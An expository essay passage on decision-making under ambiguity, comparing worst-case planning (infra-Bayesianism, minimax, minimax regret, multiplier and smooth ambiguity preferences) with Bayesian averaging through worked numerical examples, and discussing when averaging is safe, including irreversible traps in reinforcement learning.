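In one of her examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but the agent can't learn to predict how they will divide those trips between the beach and the cinema, and the division may depend on the lights. The agent can still learn the expected total and find the settings that work best under the worst division.

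Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which model is true and pessimistic within each model. It picks the model with the highest maximin value among those that still fit the data, then repeats that model's best action until the outcomes rule out some candidates. When linear equations define the models, as in the traffic example, its regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N. The regret grows only logarithmically if there is a gap, meaning that whenever a false model has at least as high a maximin value as the true one but leads to a worse action, its predictions for that action are clearly wrong.

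Inequalities are harder to learn than equations. Kosoy constructed a family of models that approach simple inequalities in *D* dimensions, for which every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as N^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)). With *D* = 101, this is N^0.98, so the agent hardly learns. This is a problem because many natural incomplete models are inequalities, including the noisy sensor, which sets a lower bound on the probability of each reading. An agent that already knows the right inequality can plan with it, but learning which one holds may take an extremely long time.

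*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to tasks with many steps. In these tasks, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length, while regret against the maximin value doesn't.

Their agent gets its forecasts from a betting market similar to the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, with one bettor for each model and an extra bettor who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. The extra bettor is needed when a forecast is too high but still consistent with the true model. For example, suppose the true model implies only that an action's average reward is at least 0.7. If the forecast is 0.9 and the actual average is 0.8, that model's bettor has nothing to bet against, but the extra bettor's profits push the forecast down.

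For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the agent's total regret over T episodes is at most about

H√(S³AT),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, an agent now needs 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times. However, the maximin value of an episode is at most 1 in this setting. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about a trillion episodes. Appel and Kosoy also say that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

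Incomplete models can be hard to learn even when they contain no probabilities. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considered models that list the allowed answers to each question. The agent predicts a set of answers. It makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual answer or includes one that isn't on the true model's list.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and 1,000 models, and the only constraint in model *k* is that the answer to question *k* is always 1. An adversary asks question *k* over and over. If the agent keeps allowing both 0 and 1, the adversary keeps answering 1. The agent is then wrong every time if model *k* is true, but no observation reveals the error. If the agent predicts only 1, the adversary answers 0, so the agent makes a mistake and eliminates just one model. The adversary can force 999 mistakes this way in a million rounds. With 1,000 complete deterministic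 hypotheses, one of them true, an agent that follows the weighted majority makes fewer than ten mistakes. In general, Kosoy proved that the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of models.

All these results assume that the class contains a true incomplete model, which is worst-case planning's version of the grain of truth. This is weaker than what averaging requires, because a model can be true while leaving most of the world undescribed. But an agent still can't check in advance whether the assumption holds.

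### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues measured the price of caution in a small experiment. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm can also cost the agent 1,000, with a probability that the reported results imply was 1% per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for that too. The table gives median regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

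| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means the cautious agent pulled it 99 times. The agent would keep pulling it forever, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

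The Bayesian's worst result depends on an extreme error in its prior. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, a single pull of that arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10*q* if the world is risky with probability *q*. This is less than 0.3 whenever *q* is above 4%, so a Bayesian that initially gave the risky world a 5% probability would avoid the trap too. The experiment supports worst-case planning for an agent that might be this badly wrong about a catastrophe, but it shows that an agent with a good prior can do much better by using it.

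In another of their tests, a wide credal set keeps the infra-Bayesian agent from changing its choice, however much evidence it sees. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change in every round. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. If the actual probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, the agent gives up an average of 0.3 rewards per round. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward probability when the agent chooses it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm at the start.

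In the extreme case, the guarantee becomes trivial. If C contains a completion on which every action yields nothing, then V is 0 and every policy is optimal, so the agent has no reason to prefer a sensible plan to a foolish one.

Appel and Kosoy reply to the charge of excessive pessimism that several incomplete models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them must do nearly as well as the highest of their maximin values. Suppose ships arrive on 90% of days, and the harbour master's list includes two true models, one that puts no limits on the probability of arrival and one that puts it at 0.8 or more. The first has a maximin value of only 0.6, from action A, but the second has one of 0.82, from action B, so a harbour master with low regret earns at least about 0.82 a day in the long run. His loss from pessimism is then limited to what his tightest true model leaves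 open. If the looser model is the only true one on his list, however, the theorem guarantees him no more than 0.6.

The maximin benchmark can also be too easy to meet. The harbour master pays 0.2 to dredge the channel, or 0.5 the next day if he leaves the silt. If each round is one day, his model has to allow for whatever he did the day before, so dredging costs 0.7 at worst and leaving the silt costs 0.5. Under worst-case planning he therefore leaves it, and he pays 0.5 a day forever with no regret relative to the benchmark. If each round is instead a ten-day episode and the model describes how silt carries over, the best policy is to dredge on the first nine days, which costs at most 2.3 per episode, or 0.23 a day. As with averaging, he needs a model that represents the delayed effect.

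### How detailed must a useful model be?

In a critical 2023 review of infra-Bayesianism, David Matolcsi doubts that incomplete models solve the problem that motivated them. He accepts that they need less detail than complete models, but suspects they would still have to be infeasibly detailed for an agent to work well. He also finds the approach unnecessarily paranoid. He guesses that neither theory will tell us much about how an advanced AI reasons, beyond the basic idea that it updates on evidence.

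One of Kosoy's examples shows why detail matters. A model of a car might include the laws of physics and the car's design but leave the driver's behaviour open. This is enough to predict that a car at rest won't be a kilometre away a second later, but not to justify driving to work, because the model allows every other driver to swerve into the agent's lane. To make the trip look worthwhile, the agent needs a model that limits how often drivers do this, and perhaps specifies how the limit varies with the road, the weather and the agent's own driving.

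A step in Appel and Kosoy's proof partly answers this. They show that, for learning purposes, a simpler model can replace any model in their multi-step setting. For each state and time, the simpler model specifies one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected reward plus the value of the next state. It leaves the results of all other actions open. If the original model is true, so is the simpler one, and an agent with low regret under the simpler model also has low regret under the original. An agent therefore doesn't need to know the results of driving recklessly, as long as it has good enough bounds on the results of driving well.

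But the simpler model still needs a bound for every state. A harbour described by thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, so the agent would need a compact rule that gives useful bounds for most of them. The regret theorems start from a given class of models, so they don't show whether such rules exist for realistic environments.

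## Is worst-case planning just averaging with a pessimistic prior?

A Bayesian can argue that a worst-case planner implicitly assigns probabilities to the free features, even though it seems to use none. In the A/B decision, the planner takes A, as would an averaging agent that was sure U was bad. If every policy that worst-case planning recommends is also the best policy under some prior, the dispute is only about which prior to use.

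### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the central result in 1928. Let C be the credal set, and let the agent choose among its policies at random, with whatever probabilities it likes. Then, under certain conditions,

max_π min_P E_P[payoff of π] = min_P max_π E_P[payoff of π],

where π ranges over the randomised policies and P over C.

The left side is the maximin value V. The right side is the most an agent could earn if it knew P, for the P in C that makes this amount lowest. That P is the *least favourable prior*, P*. (Because C is convex, a prior over its members amounts to a single member.) Knowing P never hurts, so the right side is at least as large as the left, and by the theorem the two are equal. A maximin policy is therefore a best response to P*, because it earns at least V under P* and no policy can earn more.

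*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. With finitely many outcomes and bounded payoffs, they are equal and P* exists whenever C is closed and convex. If there are also finitely many actions, a maximin policy exists. With infinitely many outcomes, the two sides are equal if payoffs are bounded and continuous and C is closed, convex and *tight*. Tight means that for every ε > 0, some compact set of outcomes has probability above 1 − ε under every member of C. The copying-bits model meets these conditions for any bounded payoff that depends on finitely many bits.

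In the A/B decision, an agent that knew the probability p that U is good would earn on average the larger of 0.6 and 0.1 + 0.9p. This is 0.6 for every p up to 5/9 and more for larger p. So V is 0.6, and every p from 0 (certainty that U is bad) to 5/9 is a least favourable prior.

### Wald's complete class

In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved the broader result that, under weak conditions, for any decision procedure some Bayesian procedure does at least as well whatever the truth is. David Pearce gave a sharper version in 1984 for problems with finitely many states and actions. He showed that every policy is either a best response to some prior or strictly worse in every state than some randomised policy.

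To see why, add to the A/B decision a third action D that yields 0.7 if U is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Neither A nor B beats D in both cases. But taking A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 yields 0.72 if U is good and 0.45 if it is bad, so D is a mistake whatever the agent believes. If D yielded 0.5 in the bad case, no mixture of A and B would beat it in both cases, and D would be the best action for any p between 1/2 and 4/7.

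Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility but always chooses as if maximising it. This applies to the minimax rule too. The result is a strong argument for the Bayesian, since a policy that no prior supports gives up payoff for certain. But it shows only that some prior would justify the choice, and the agent may need to solve the worst-case problem to find that prior.

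### A prior that depends on the payoffs

A Bayesian's belief about U should not depend on which bets are on offer, but a least favourable prior can. Suppose B′ swaps B's payoffs, yielding 0.1 if U is good and 1 if U is bad. A worst-case planner prefers A to both B and B′. If A is worth 0.6, a single belief can justify both choices, because B and B′ are each worth only 0.55 at p = 1/2.

If A's payoff drops to 0.5, the planner still takes A each time. But preferring A to B requires p to be at most 4/9, and preferring A to B′ requires p to be at least 5/9, so no single belief supports both choices.

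The Bayesian can answer that the planner should judge both decisions as one policy, as with the two bets that together guarantee a gain. If both decisions depend on the same U, taking B and B′ yields 1.1 in total in every case, while taking A twice yields 1. The planner then takes B and B′, as would an averaging agent with p = 1/2. Worst-case planning still matches averaging with some prior, but that prior now depends on the whole list of decisions. If the list changes, the prior may change even though the agent has learned nothing about U.

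### A best response that isn't safe

Suppose an agent must guess the first odd bit and earns 1 if it is right. The model allows any probability for that bit. The least favourable prior gives each value probability 1/2, and under that prior every way of guessing has an expected reward of 1/2. But always guessing 1 earns 0 in the worst case, and only guessing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

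Grünwald and Dawid conclude that finding the least favourable distribution in this case is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the safe act. No other prior helps, because any other prior makes one of the two guesses strictly better than the coin toss. An averaging agent could break ties by choosing, among its best responses, the one with the highest worst case, but it would then need worst-case planning to decide what to do.

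### Policies without a coin

The minimax theorem also applies only if the agent can randomise. In the guessing example, a deterministic policy guarantees only 0, while an agent that knew p could always expect at least 1/2, so the two sides of the equation differ.

A worst-case planner who cannot randomize can also make choices that no prior supports. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, describe two urns of a hundred balls. One has 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the other has white and black balls in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on white from the known urn, on white from the unknown urn, or on black from the unknown urn. The planner takes the first bet, which wins with probability 0.49, because each of the others might have no chance of winning. But under any prior about the unknown urn, at least one of the other two bets wins with probability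 at least 1/2. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that tossing a fair coin to choose between those two bets wins with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the unknown urn contains.

The toss helps only if the agent takes the worst case over the whole plan. If it considers the worst case only after the coin lands, for the bet it then holds, the value is 0 again. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, gives axioms under which an agent's preferences reveal how strongly it believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty.

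Sometimes the randomness comes from the world. In one of Greinecker and Kuzmics's examples, a trader can buy or sell at most one unit of an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. Suppose the probability that the asset will be worth 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 in his credal set, so its expected value is between −1/2 and 1/2. If he sees the price first and plans for the worst, he refuses to trade at any price in that range. Economists have used such refusals to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

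Now suppose that he must place an order in advance, stating what to do at each price, and that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. He would do better to buy at every price below 0 and sell at every price above 0 than to buy only below −1/2 and sell only above 1/2. He expects to make equal amounts of extra purchases and extra sales, at average prices of −1/4 and 1/4, which adds 0.125 to his expected profit whatever the asset turns out to be worth. A Bayesian who gave each value probability 1/2 would place the same order.

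Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, in a much more general trading model, if no belief supports an order, some other single order strictly beats it. A trader who judges whole orders in advance is therefore indistinguishable from a Bayesian, even without a coin. This result depends on prices varying, and many decisions have no such variation.

### Log loss and maximum entropy

When forecasts are scored by log loss, worst-case planning and averaging with a pessimistic prior give the same forecast. Grünwald and Dawid show that when C is closed and convex, under very general conditions, the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected log loss is the member of C with the highest entropy. This forecast is unique and needs no randomisation, so the agent can't end up with a higher worst-case loss by breaking a tie the wrong way.

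Suppose a harbour master knows only that at most two ships arrive on any day and that the average number is 4/7. The maximum entropy forecast gives 0, 1 and 2 ships probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Its log loss is 0.807 bits on a day without ships, and each ship adds one bit. The expected loss is therefore 0.807 + 4/7, or about 1.38 bits, under every completion of the model. No forecast has a lower expected loss under the maximum entropy completion, so no other forecast can have a lower worst case.

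The same reasoning applies to other payoffs once "entropy" has a more general meaning. For any loss, Grünwald and Dawid define the entropy of P as the lowest expected loss that an agent could achieve if it knew P. When the minimax theorem holds and a safe act exists, that act is a best response to the distribution with the highest entropy in this sense. But different losses can have different highest-entropy distributions. If the model leaves U open, the safest forecast of U under log loss is 1/2. When A's payoff is 0.5, an agent that acts on that forecast chooses B over A, even though B's worst-case payoff is 0.1.

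This defence of maximum entropy therefore applies to agents whose payoff is log loss, as in data compression and some kinds of gambling. It doesn't remove the dependence on language either, because changing the base measure for a continuous quantity changes the decision problem. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use either rule, and they note that conflicts between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also arise in their general version.

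### Minimax regret

Several rules lie between averaging and worst-case planning. One is *minimax regret*, which compares each action with what the agent could have earned if it had known P:

choose π to minimise max_P (max_π′ E_P[payoff of π′] − E_P[payoff of π]).

In the original A/B decision, A has a regret of 0.4 if U is good, and B has a regret of 0.5 if U is bad. Regret is zero in the other two cases. If the agent takes B with probability q, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − q) if U is good and 0.5q if U is bad. These are equal at q = 4/9, which gives the lowest worst-case regret, about 0.22. Minimizing worst-case regret requires no probabilities beyond those in the credal set, but it does require the agent to know every action it could have taken.

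This last assumption can make the rule behave strangely. If the agent can't flip a coin to choose, it takes A, because A's worst regret is 0.4 and B's is 0.5. If we then add an action that yields 1.2 if U is good and 0 if it is bad, A's regret in the good case rises to 0.6. The new action has a regret of 0.6 in the bad case, and B's worst regret is still 0.5. The agent therefore switches from A to B because of an option it rejects.

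For forecasting, minimax regret leads back to averaging. Suppose the odd bits are either fair coin tosses or all ones, and an agent must forecast a hundred of them. The fair-coin forecast has the lowest worst-case log loss, 100 bits, but it also loses 100 bits if every odd bit is a one. An equal mixture of the two hypotheses loses about 101 bits if the bits are coin tosses and about 1 bit if they are all ones. Its regret is about 1 bit either way, and no forecast can do much better. In general, the forecast with the lowest worst-case regret over a list of hypotheses is a Bayesian mixture with the least favourable weights. Information theorists call this the redundancy-capacity theorem, and Grünwald and Dawid extend its minimax equality to other losses.

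### Caution about the weights

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the prior over completions but make the agent cautious about relying on it. The value of an action is

Σᵢ wᵢ φ(Eᵢ[payoff]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, a loss in one completion counts for more than an equal gain in another. With φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, a larger α means more caution.

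With the earlier mixture of the fair coin, all ones and the digits of pi, and with U as the first odd bit, averaging gives B a value of 0.775. Under the smooth rule, B is worth the same as a sure 0.67 at α = 5, 0.62 at α = 10 and 0.58 at α = 20, so the agent switches to A when α reaches about 14.

Klibanoff and colleagues argue that their rule separates the agent's information, represented by the weights, from its caution, represented by φ, whereas a wide credal set may reflect either little information or great caution. They describe worst-case planning as the extreme case of unlimited caution. But the rule requires a prior over completions, and it protects only against completions with positive weight. In the example, the value of B never falls below 0.55, its value under the fair coin, although some completions of the copying rule give it a value of 0.1.

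Denti and Pomatto (2022) derived the smooth rule from axioms for an agent that believes data could reveal the true distribution. That condition may not hold for free features that follow no stable pattern.

### A price on departures from a model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a different approach in 2001. Their *multiplier preferences* start from one reference model Q and let an imaginary opponent replace it with any distribution P, at a price proportional to the KL divergence of P from Q. An action is worth

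min_P {E_P[payoff] + λ KL(P‖Q)}.

A high λ heavily penalizes departures from Q, so the agent trusts Q. Suppose Q gives U a 3/4 probability of being good. At λ = 1, B is worth 0.69 and the agent takes it. At λ = 0.5, the opponent lowers the probability to about 0.33, B is worth 0.59, and the agent takes A.

With a single reference model Q, this rule makes exactly the same choices as an averaging agent that accepts Q but is more averse to risk, because the minimum equals −λ ln E_Q[e^(−payoff/λ)]. The rule assumes that the truth is close to Q in KL divergence. It offers no protection against events that Q rules out, because the KL penalty for any model that gives them positive probability is infinite. For example, if Q is the completion in which every odd bit is a one, B is worth 1 at every λ.

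Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker with a set S of models who suspects that none is correct, such as someone who sets climate policy using several climate models. Their main example values an action at

min_P {E_P[payoff] + λ min_Q KL(P‖Q)}, with Q in S.

This is the lowest of the multiplier values under the models in S. As λ grows without limit, the criterion becomes ordinary worst-case planning over S. On this view, a worst-case planner allows for uncertainty about which model in S is right but ignores the possibility that all of them are wrong.

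An agent with that further concern has to give up even certainty independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept. At λ = 0.5 and a reference probability of 3/4, the agent prefers A to B. If a coin toss decides whether it gets its chosen action's payoff or nothing, every expected payoff halves. A is then worth 0.3 and B 0.34, so the agent prefers B. The agent is less cautious when less is at stake, which may be sensible, but its choice then depends on the scale of the payoffs.

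Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, takes an average of the multiplier values instead of the lowest:

Σ_Q w_Q min_P {E_P[payoff] + λ KL(P‖Q)}.

The rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose that the agent has two models with equal weight, which put the probability that U is good at 0.75 and 0.9, and let λ be 0.5:

| Rule | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the two models | 0.84 | B |
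| Worse of the two models | 0.775 | B |
| Average of the two multiplier values | 0.69 | B |
| Lower of the two multiplier values | 0.59 | A |
| Worst completion if U is left open | 0.1 | A |

Lanzani's agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and also adjusts λ. The better its models have explained the past, the less it worries that they are all wrong. If they are all false, an agent that judges its models leniently ends up in the long run at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as an ordinary misspecified Bayesian might. An agent that judges them too strictly ends up planning for the worst case over every distribution that the true one doesn't rule out.

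An agent that judges its models by a likelihood-ratio test falls between the two. Lanzani shows that only this behaviour ensures both that the agent earns at least its safe payoff in the long run, even if all its models are false, and that it has no regret if one of them is true. Ordinary averaging and multiplier preferences with a fixed λ can't guarantee both. For example, the harbour master whose mooring fee kept ships away used averaging and earned less than the 0.6 a day that A guarantees.

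The likelihood-ratio agent may never settle on one action either. While it takes a cautious action whose results fit its models well, its concern fades, and it tries something bolder. The bolder action produces results that don't fit its models, so it goes back to being cautious. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain cycles in monetary policy. His analysis assumes that each action always produces outcomes from the same distribution, so that past fit is a reasonable predictor of future fit.

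### Pessimism about the leading hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the posterior determine the set over which the agent takes the worst case. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total. It then chooses

max_π min_ν V_ν(π),

where ν ranges over the hypotheses it has kept and V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if ν is true. Suppose that one hypothesis has weight 0.97 and gives U a 0.9 probability of being good, and another has weight 0.03 and makes U certainly bad. With β = 0.95 the agent ignores the second hypothesis, values B at 0.91 and takes it. With β = 0.98 it includes the second, values B at 0.1 and takes A.

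Such an agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions for it. The agent draws a hypothesis and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and asks for help if they predict that the mentor would do sufficiently better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking tends to zero.

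Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it in which all reward stops forever once some event E occurs. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so μ_E keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the weight of μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the hypotheses that the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. If μ has prior weight *w*, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

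1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*).

The agent doesn't need a description of E in advance, as long as its hypotheses include μ_E. The construction is essentially Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, used here to prevent disasters rather than to lock in a bad policy.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, β must be 0.9999 for a guarantee of 90%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. They also allow only deterministic policies when they compute the worst case, so their agent can't protect itself by tossing a coin when it has a single guess at an unpredictable bit.

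All these guarantees assume that the true environment has positive prior weight. If it doesn't, the leading hypotheses may all share the same error. In the copying-bits example with hypotheses P and Q, Q eventually holds nearly all the weight, so an agent with β = 0.95 considers only Q and loses the copying rule, just as the averaging agent did.

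## Under which conditions is averaging safe?

An agent that has lost the copying rule still gets the same payoff if nothing it does depends on the even bits. Whether averaging is safe therefore depends on the decision as well as the prior, and an agent can often check the decision even when it can't check the prior.

### The choice is the same across the weights

Let Dᵢ be the expected payoff of B minus the expected payoff of A if completion Pᵢ is true. An agent that averages with weights wᵢ takes B when Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ is positive. If B is better under every completion, this sum is positive for all weights, so the agent doesn't need to justify the ones it uses. If B is better under some completions and worse under others, the agent can work out how much the weights can change before its choice changes.

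Let U again be the first odd bit. The advantage of B is then −0.05 under the fair coin and 0.4 under both all ones and the digits of pi. If the fair coin has weight w, the average advantage is 0.4 − 0.45w, which is positive for w below 8/9. So the agent that gave the fair coin a weight of 1/2 would also take B under a wide range of other weights.

This range covers only the three completions in the mixture. To allow for others, the agent can ask what would happen if it moved a share ε of its weight to the completions that are worst for B, where U is certainly bad and B's advantage is −0.5. The average advantage becomes

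0.175(1 − ε) − 0.5ε,

which stays positive until ε reaches about 26%. An agent that starts with the fair coin alone has less room. It takes A, but it would switch to B after moving just over 11% of its weight to completions on which U is certainly good.

The agent still has to decide how large a shift to consider. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) derives a range from the agent's own distribution over models. With two possible states, the range is an interval of probabilities that widens as the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity. If the whole interval lies on one side of 5/9, the choice between A and B is settled.

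The check has to use the weights at the time of the decision. The agent who spread probability evenly over sequences and the agent who spread it evenly over totals agreed about the first odd bit, but they chose differently after a single observation.

### The mixture is right about the quantity in use

A mixture can be wrong about the world and still correctly predict the one quantity that determines the payoff. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) makes this idea precise. An agent has a credal set C but predicts with a single "pragmatic" distribution P̃, which need not belong to C. Roughly, P̃ is *safe* for a kind of prediction if, whichever member of C is true, those predictions are on average as good as the agent expects.

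Safety comes in degrees. Suppose the agent predicts Y after observing X. Grünwald calls P̃ *valid* if it gives the correct distribution of Y for each value of X under every P in C. A weaker property is *squared-error optimality*, which requires only the correct mean:

E_P̃[Y | X] = E_P[Y | X] for every P in C.

For example, suppose a harbour master predicts how long ships take to unload. The true mean is two hours per hundred tonnes of cargo. Actual times vary around it with a standard deviation of one hour on calm days and three hours on rough days, and half the days are rough. He fits a regression that assumes normal noise with the same spread every day. With enough data, his variance estimate settles at (1 + 9)/2 = 5, a standard deviation of about 2.24 hours.

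His mean forecasts are correct, so he can safely use them to budget for a crew that he pays by the hour. He is also right about his average squared error, which is 5. Grünwald and van Ommen call this property reliability and show that the best-fitting linear model has it even when the noise varies in this way.

But his 95% intervals, which extend 4.38 hours on each side of the mean, contain nearly every unloading time on calm days and only about 86% on rough days. He thinks a ship has a 3.7% chance of overrunning by more than four hours, but on rough days the chance is 9.1%. Suppose such an overrun costs 20 and he could avoid the risk for 1. On a rough day he declines, because he calculates an expected loss of 0.74 when it is actually 1.82. He can find the error by counting calm and rough days separately. When he counts all days together, his intervals contain about 93% of the times, which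 looks nearly right.

Even the mean forecasts are safe only if the agent finds the best-fitting model, and Bayesian averaging was slow to find it in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

A distribution can also give reliable intervals but lead to unreliable bets. Grünwald considers an agent that estimates a mean θ from ten normal measurements with standard deviation 1, in effect using a flat prior. Its 95% intervals contain θ 95% of the time, whatever θ is. Suppose that in each of many experiments someone offers to sell the agent a ticket for 1 that pays 2 if θ is positive. The agent buys the ticket whenever it thinks θ is probably positive. If θ is always −0.1, it buys about 38% of the time and loses every time it buys.

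Filling a gap in a model arbitrarily is sometimes harmless. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows has no car behind it. If the contestant's first choice was right, the host can open either of the other two, and nobody knows how he chooses. Most solutions assume that he tosses a fair coin, which implies that switching wins with probability 2/3 whichever door he opens. If he in fact favours one door, 2/3 is the wrong probability for each particular door he opens, but always switching still wins 2/3 of the time overall. Grünwald proves a similar result for other payoffs that treat the doors alike.

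He would like every statistical analysis to come with a list of the inferences for which it is safe. He admits that his theory is still too complicated for this to be realistic. The list would also depend on the credal set C, so an agent with the wrong C could certify an unsafe forecast as safe.

### The free features do not respond to the policy

An agent that averages usually compares its actions under one distribution for the free features. This is correct only if its policy doesn't change that distribution. Weather normally meets this condition. A harbour master's plans don't affect the chance of rain, so he can use past frequencies to evaluate a policy he has never tried.

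A counterparty who selects which bets to offer breaks the condition, even if he doesn't affect any outcome. One of Grünwald's examples fits the A/B decision. Suppose the harbour master knows that U is good on 90% of days. Each morning he also hears whether a lookout has seen a sail, but he does not know how sightings relate to U. If he ignores the lookout and always takes B, he expects 0.91 a day, which is his true expected payoff under every distribution in his credal set.

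An agent that updates every distribution separately does worse here. After either report from the lookout, the probability that U is good could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call *dilation*. An agent that then plans for the worst takes A. A worst-case agent that chose its whole policy in advance would take B, because always taking B guarantees 0.91.

Now suppose that a merchant hears the lookout's report and offers B only on mornings without a sighting, and that U is always bad on those mornings. B then pays 0.1 every time, although the harbour master still expects 0.91. His figure of 90% is still correct over all days, but it is wrong for the days on which he bets because the merchant uses the report to choose them. Omega used the same kind of selection and also predicted the bets.

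The harbour master can check for selection by recording U on days when nobody offers him a bet. If U is good on 90% of all days but on only five of the ten days with offers, he has reason to be suspicious, because offers made regardless of U would produce a result at least this bad about once in 600 times. But a merchant who expects the check can make fair offers until the stakes are high.

A decision about the weather can still fail the condition. If the harbour master publishes a storm warning and ships stay away because of it, his policy affects the arrivals, though not the storm. He then needs a model of how captains respond, like the one he lacked when his mooring fee drove ships away.

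### Mistakes are small, repeated and reversible

If an agent can correct a mistake, a bad prior reduces its reward only until it discovers the mistake. Suppose U is now fixed but unknown, either good on all of the next 1,000 days or bad on all of them. If the agent tries B on the first day and gets 0.1, it knows that U is bad and can take A from then on. It earns 599.5 in total, only 0.5 less than if it had always taken A. If U is good, it earns 1,000.

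Suppose instead that taking B when U is bad closes the harbour permanently, so the agent earns 0.1 on the first day and nothing afterwards. The table compares both cases with a single decision.

| Situation | Probability of good above which the agent tries B | Loss from trying B if U is bad |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 days, can return to A | 0.00125 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 days, harbour closes | 0.6 | 599.9 |

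When the mistake is reversible, almost any prior leads to the same sensible experiment. With the trap, an agent that thinks U is good with probability 0.7 tries B, and if U is bad, it loses everything it could have earned later. Bayes' rule corrects its belief after one day, but too late to help. Taking the risk can still be reasonable if the probability is well founded, but it is dangerous if the probability is arbitrary and the agent gets no chance to improve it.

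Small daily risks can also add up to a trap. Suppose B pays 1 a day but has a known 1% chance each day of paying nothing and ending all later payoff. An agent that compares only today's average payoffs prefers B (0.99) to A (0.6). But over 1,000 days, always choosing B earns about 99 on average, while always choosing A earns 600. Averaging over whole policies avoids this particular error because the agent then counts the later payoff it would lose. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses a similar case, a variation of Russian roulette in which an average over many players misrepresents what happens to one player over time. It also gives a simple example that state-of-the-art learning algorithms fail to solve.

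Some traps have no safe action like A. A version of an example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has two buttons. In one world, pressing the left button first yields a reward of 1 a day forever, and pressing the right one first yields nothing forever. In the other world, the buttons are reversed. As with Arora and colleagues' adversary, which punishes one first action forever, every policy, including worst-case planning, has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T days in one of the two worlds.

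An agent whose regret grows in proportion to time has failed to learn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps can make such regret unavoidable even when the agent has only finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true, so a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition of *recoverability*, which requires that an agent can make up for its earlier mistakes by acting optimally from then on.

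Many learning algorithms assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) compares this to assuming that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that wrongly assumes normal noise often does only slightly worse, while one that wrongly assumes the agent can recover may fail catastrophically.

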